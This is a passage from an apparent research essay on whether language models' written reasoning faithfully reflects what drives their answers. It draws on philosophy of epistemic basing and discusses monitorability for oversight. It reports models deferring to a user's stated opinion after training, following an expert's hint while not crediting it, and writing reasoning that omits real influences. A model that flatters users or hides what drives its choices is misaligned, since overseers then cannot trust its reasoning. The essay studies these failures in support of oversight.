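In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat their husband's last doughnut, and adds that they think the answer is no. In the text Hase and Potts print, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before training mentions the user's opinion but doesn't say that it affected the answer (they say it didn't mention the opinion). After training, the model writes that it would normally say yes, then "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers no. The new reasoning is clearly more useful, but the training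 may have taught the model to follow a new procedure (work out an answer, then defer to the user) instead of describing its old one better, and measuring simulatability can't show which happened.

It can't tell the four imaginary models apart either, since all four would answer 11 if Tom had 4 boxes instead of 3, as their text predicts. A simulator could also solve such an easy problem without the reasoning, so reading it wouldn't improve the simulator's predictions for any of the four. Hase and Potts partly avoid this by choosing general alterations on which the simulator and the model disagree about the right answer.

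### Matching the support that the text displays

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare what each step depends on with what the text presents as its support. For each step, and for the answer, they look for a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows. D₂ is the information from those steps, and D₁ is the extra information from any others. The unfaithful share is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). This measure should detect a step that appears to follow from the second line but actually depends on the fifth. They score efficiency separately, so reasoning that takes a detour can still be faithful.

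Both quantities take the question as given and count only information from earlier steps. The bypasser's answer comes entirely from the question, so D₁ and D₂ are both zero for that answer and there is no share to calculate. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead uses separate measures for whether the reasoning is sufficient, complete and necessary.

### Causing a belief without being the reason for it

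Epistemologists face a similar problem in saying what makes something the reason for which a person holds a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* surveys their attempts. Most hold that the reason must cause the belief, but *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* points out that "mere causation is not enough". In an example from Alvin Plantinga, you suddenly see Sylvia and believe that you see her. Rattled, you spill hot tea on your leg and come to believe that your leg hurts. The first belief helped cause the second but isn't your evidence for it. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

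Written reasoning could lead to a right answer by a similarly odd route. Suppose a model writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7", and the number 12 triggers its memory of a riddle about a dozen eggs, whose answer happens to be 7. The model gives the riddle's answer, but would have guessed if the text had contained any other product. The content of the text caused the answer and agrees with it, but the model didn't reach 7 by following the arithmetic, as a reader would suppose.

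John Turri's solution for people requires a reason to cause the belief in a way that shows one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. The philosopher Blake-Turner notes that causal theorists have begun to appeal to such dispositions. The idea is easy to test on a language model. The reader habitually subtracts 5 from any stated product from 6 to 20, while the riddle works only for 12. One edit might not expose the accidental route through the riddle, but a series of edits with predicted answers would.

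Kevin McCain, who uses an interventionist account of causation, instead requires a reason to be a *direct* cause. This excludes seeing Sylvia as a reason for believing that your leg hurts, because the pain comes between the two. It also means that a conclusion is based only on the last step of an argument. Tom's 7 would be based on "12 − 5 = 7" but not on "3 × 4 = 12". McCain replies that a belief can depend on earlier reasons without being based on them. But an overseer who wants to find the error in a long plan needs the earlier steps too, so this requirement is too restrictive for written reasoning.

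Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes two alternatives, both of which fit language models badly. On a dispositional account, you hold a belief for a reason if you would tend to revise the belief or give it up when you lost the reason. The checker keeps its answer when it loses the text, so this account makes the same mistake as the but-for test. The other account appeals to what people would say if asked for their reasons. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told models that an expert had concluded in favour of a wrong option, which made three of them choose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

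### A reason that would have been enough

Keith Lehrer argued that a reason can be the basis for a belief without causing it. In his example, all the evidence suggests that a lawyer's client committed seven gruesome murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The superstitious lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent of it. Like everyone else, the lawyer badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found, so the argument alone could not have convinced him. Lehrer thinks the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge, and so must be a basis for his belief. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the belief comes solely from the cards.

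Marshall Swain tried to keep a causal theory while agreeing with Lehrer. On his account, a reason counts as a basis for a belief if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been absent and the person still had both the reason and the belief. Swain calls such a reason a *pseudo-overdeterminant*. The lawyer's argument qualifies because, if he had believed in the client's innocence without the cards, his contrary desire could not have been preventing that belief.

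This repair would also count text that had no effect on the answer. For example, a bypasser might calculate 7 internally without using its text, but would have used the text to get 7 if the internal calculation had been missing. On Swain's theory, the 7 is therefore based on the text.

Joseph Tolliver objects that Swain's definition can count one belief as the basis for another when it isn't. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, and not the other way round. But if she had held both beliefs without measuring, her belief about the period could have led her to the one about the length, so Swain's definition seems to count each belief as a basis for the other. Post-hoc reasoning has the same structure. A model settles on 7 and then writes sums that give 7. If it hadn't already settled on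 7, the sums could have led it to that answer, so Swain's definition would count the rationalisation as a reason. Halpern's definition avoids this by holding fixed what the model actually did.

### Which cases pass

The remaining hard case is a true but incomplete account. In the example of the two suppliers, suppose the model writes that the second delivers faster and chooses it. The model used that sentence and would have chosen the first supplier without it. But it would also have chosen the first if the user hadn't mentioned that a colleague likes the second, and the written reasoning omits this influence.

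In the table, "yes" means that the result counts as evidence of faithfulness. Truncation removes all the reasoning, the corruption test requires the answer to change to a particular new one, and the paraphrase test rewrites the sums as a chatty paragraph. "Prediction" means whether an observer relying on the text would correctly predict the answer to an altered question. The freak-route model's guesses are assumed to be wrong.

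| Case | Truncation | Corruption | Paraphrase | Probability drop (*LIFT*) | Stance and influence (*RFEval*) | Similar problems | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | If it needs the text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bypasser | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bypasser with the text as an unused backup | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checker | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
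| Style-follower | Possibly | No | Possibly not | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incomplete account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If speed is the right criterion | Not if the remark is removed |
| Freak route | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The checker gets the same results as both bypassers in every column, so none of these definitions can distinguish it from them. The incomplete account does well under almost every definition. Prediction reveals the omission only if someone thinks to remove the colleague's remark.

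### Four claims that "faithful" runs together

Researchers would disagree less if they said which claim they were making. The weakest claim is that the text affected the answer. To establish it, they need a specified edit that shifts the answer's probability by more than it varies between unedited runs, and a harmless edit of similar size that doesn't. *LIFT*'s score is evidence for this claim. The style-follower's text also affects its answer, if the edit changes the text's layout.

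A second claim is that the text was an actual cause of this particular answer. The best evidence comes from changing the text while holding fixed the model's internal route from the question to the answer, as Halpern's definition requires.

Experiments that alter a model's internal states need a control with scrambled labels. Eftekharizadeh, who studied explanations given after the answer, found a direction in one model's internal states that corresponded to which option the expert had named. Altering the states along it had a larger effect than altering them along a comparable random direction, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the expert had named, so the comparison with a random direction was not good evidence that the model was using this information. Eftekharizadeh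 adds that failing the scrambled-label control shows only that causal use is "not established", because the model may use the information by another route.

To support the claim that the text's *content* mattered, researchers need both a paraphrase test and a corruption test with several predicted answers. Of the four imaginary models, only the reader passes both.

The most demanding claim is that the text left out nothing important. One way to test it comes from McCain's theory, in which a set of reasons is the basis for a belief only if the person would still hold the belief with those reasons in place and its other direct causes removed. If the colleague's remark affects the choice of supplier directly, deleting it while keeping the sentence about delivery will change the choice, so delivery speed wasn't the whole basis. If the remark works only by shaping what the model writes, this experiment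 won't detect it, and researchers have to remove the remark and let the model reason again. Researchers can test only the omissions they think of, so they should list the factors they varied when they make the claim.

Zaman and Srivastava provide evidence that reasoning in real models can affect the answer even when it leaves out something else that influenced the answer. They took reasoning that failed to mention a hint the model had followed and replaced it with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one.

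They also used a method that trains a model to forget what a reasoning step says, then checks whether the answer it gives *without* written reasoning changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the reasoning they could test contained a step that changed this answer when forgotten. The method tests yet another property, because it provides evidence that the text describes something the model relies on, whether or not the model relies on the text. For example, the bypasser could pass because forgetting that 3 × 4 = 12 would disrupt its internal calculation, although it never reads the sum it writes.

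### Does monitoring need faithfulness?

Some researchers think faithfulness is the wrong target for oversight. Li and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues' view that *monitorability* is what matters when monitoring a running system. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors if a monitor in that class can use the reasoning or response to detect the behaviour in new cases more accurately than a baseline does. An overseer who wants to stop a fraudulent bank transfer needs a warning, whether or not the words that gave the warning also caused the transfer. Monitorability is also much easier to measure, because researchers can check whether the transfer was fraudulent but can't directly observe why the model made it.

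This is a good argument when the overseer knows what to look for and has realistic test cases. But a good result depends on the monitor as well as the text. In Li and colleagues' study of code analyses, the panel of language models agreed only slightly with the human labels (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.15), while two people judging the same material agreed moderately (0.56). A monitor can also succeed without help from the reasoning. In Li and colleagues' other study, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. Claims that reasoning helps a monitor therefore need a comparison of results with and without the text, as in Hase and Potts.

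The more serious reply is that a reader can learn from a text what a model will do without learning why. The model that chose the second supplier announced its choice, and a monitor watching for that choice would have caught it every time. But an overseer who believed the stated reason would still expect the model to choose the same supplier once the colleague's remark was removed. Hase and Potts found a real example of such a limit, in which training that made models much easier to monitor for hints in favour of an answer did little for hints against one. Test results for known kinds of behaviour may justify using a monitor on those kinds. To trust it with untested kinds, an overseer needs some evidence that the reasoning reports what drives the model's choices.
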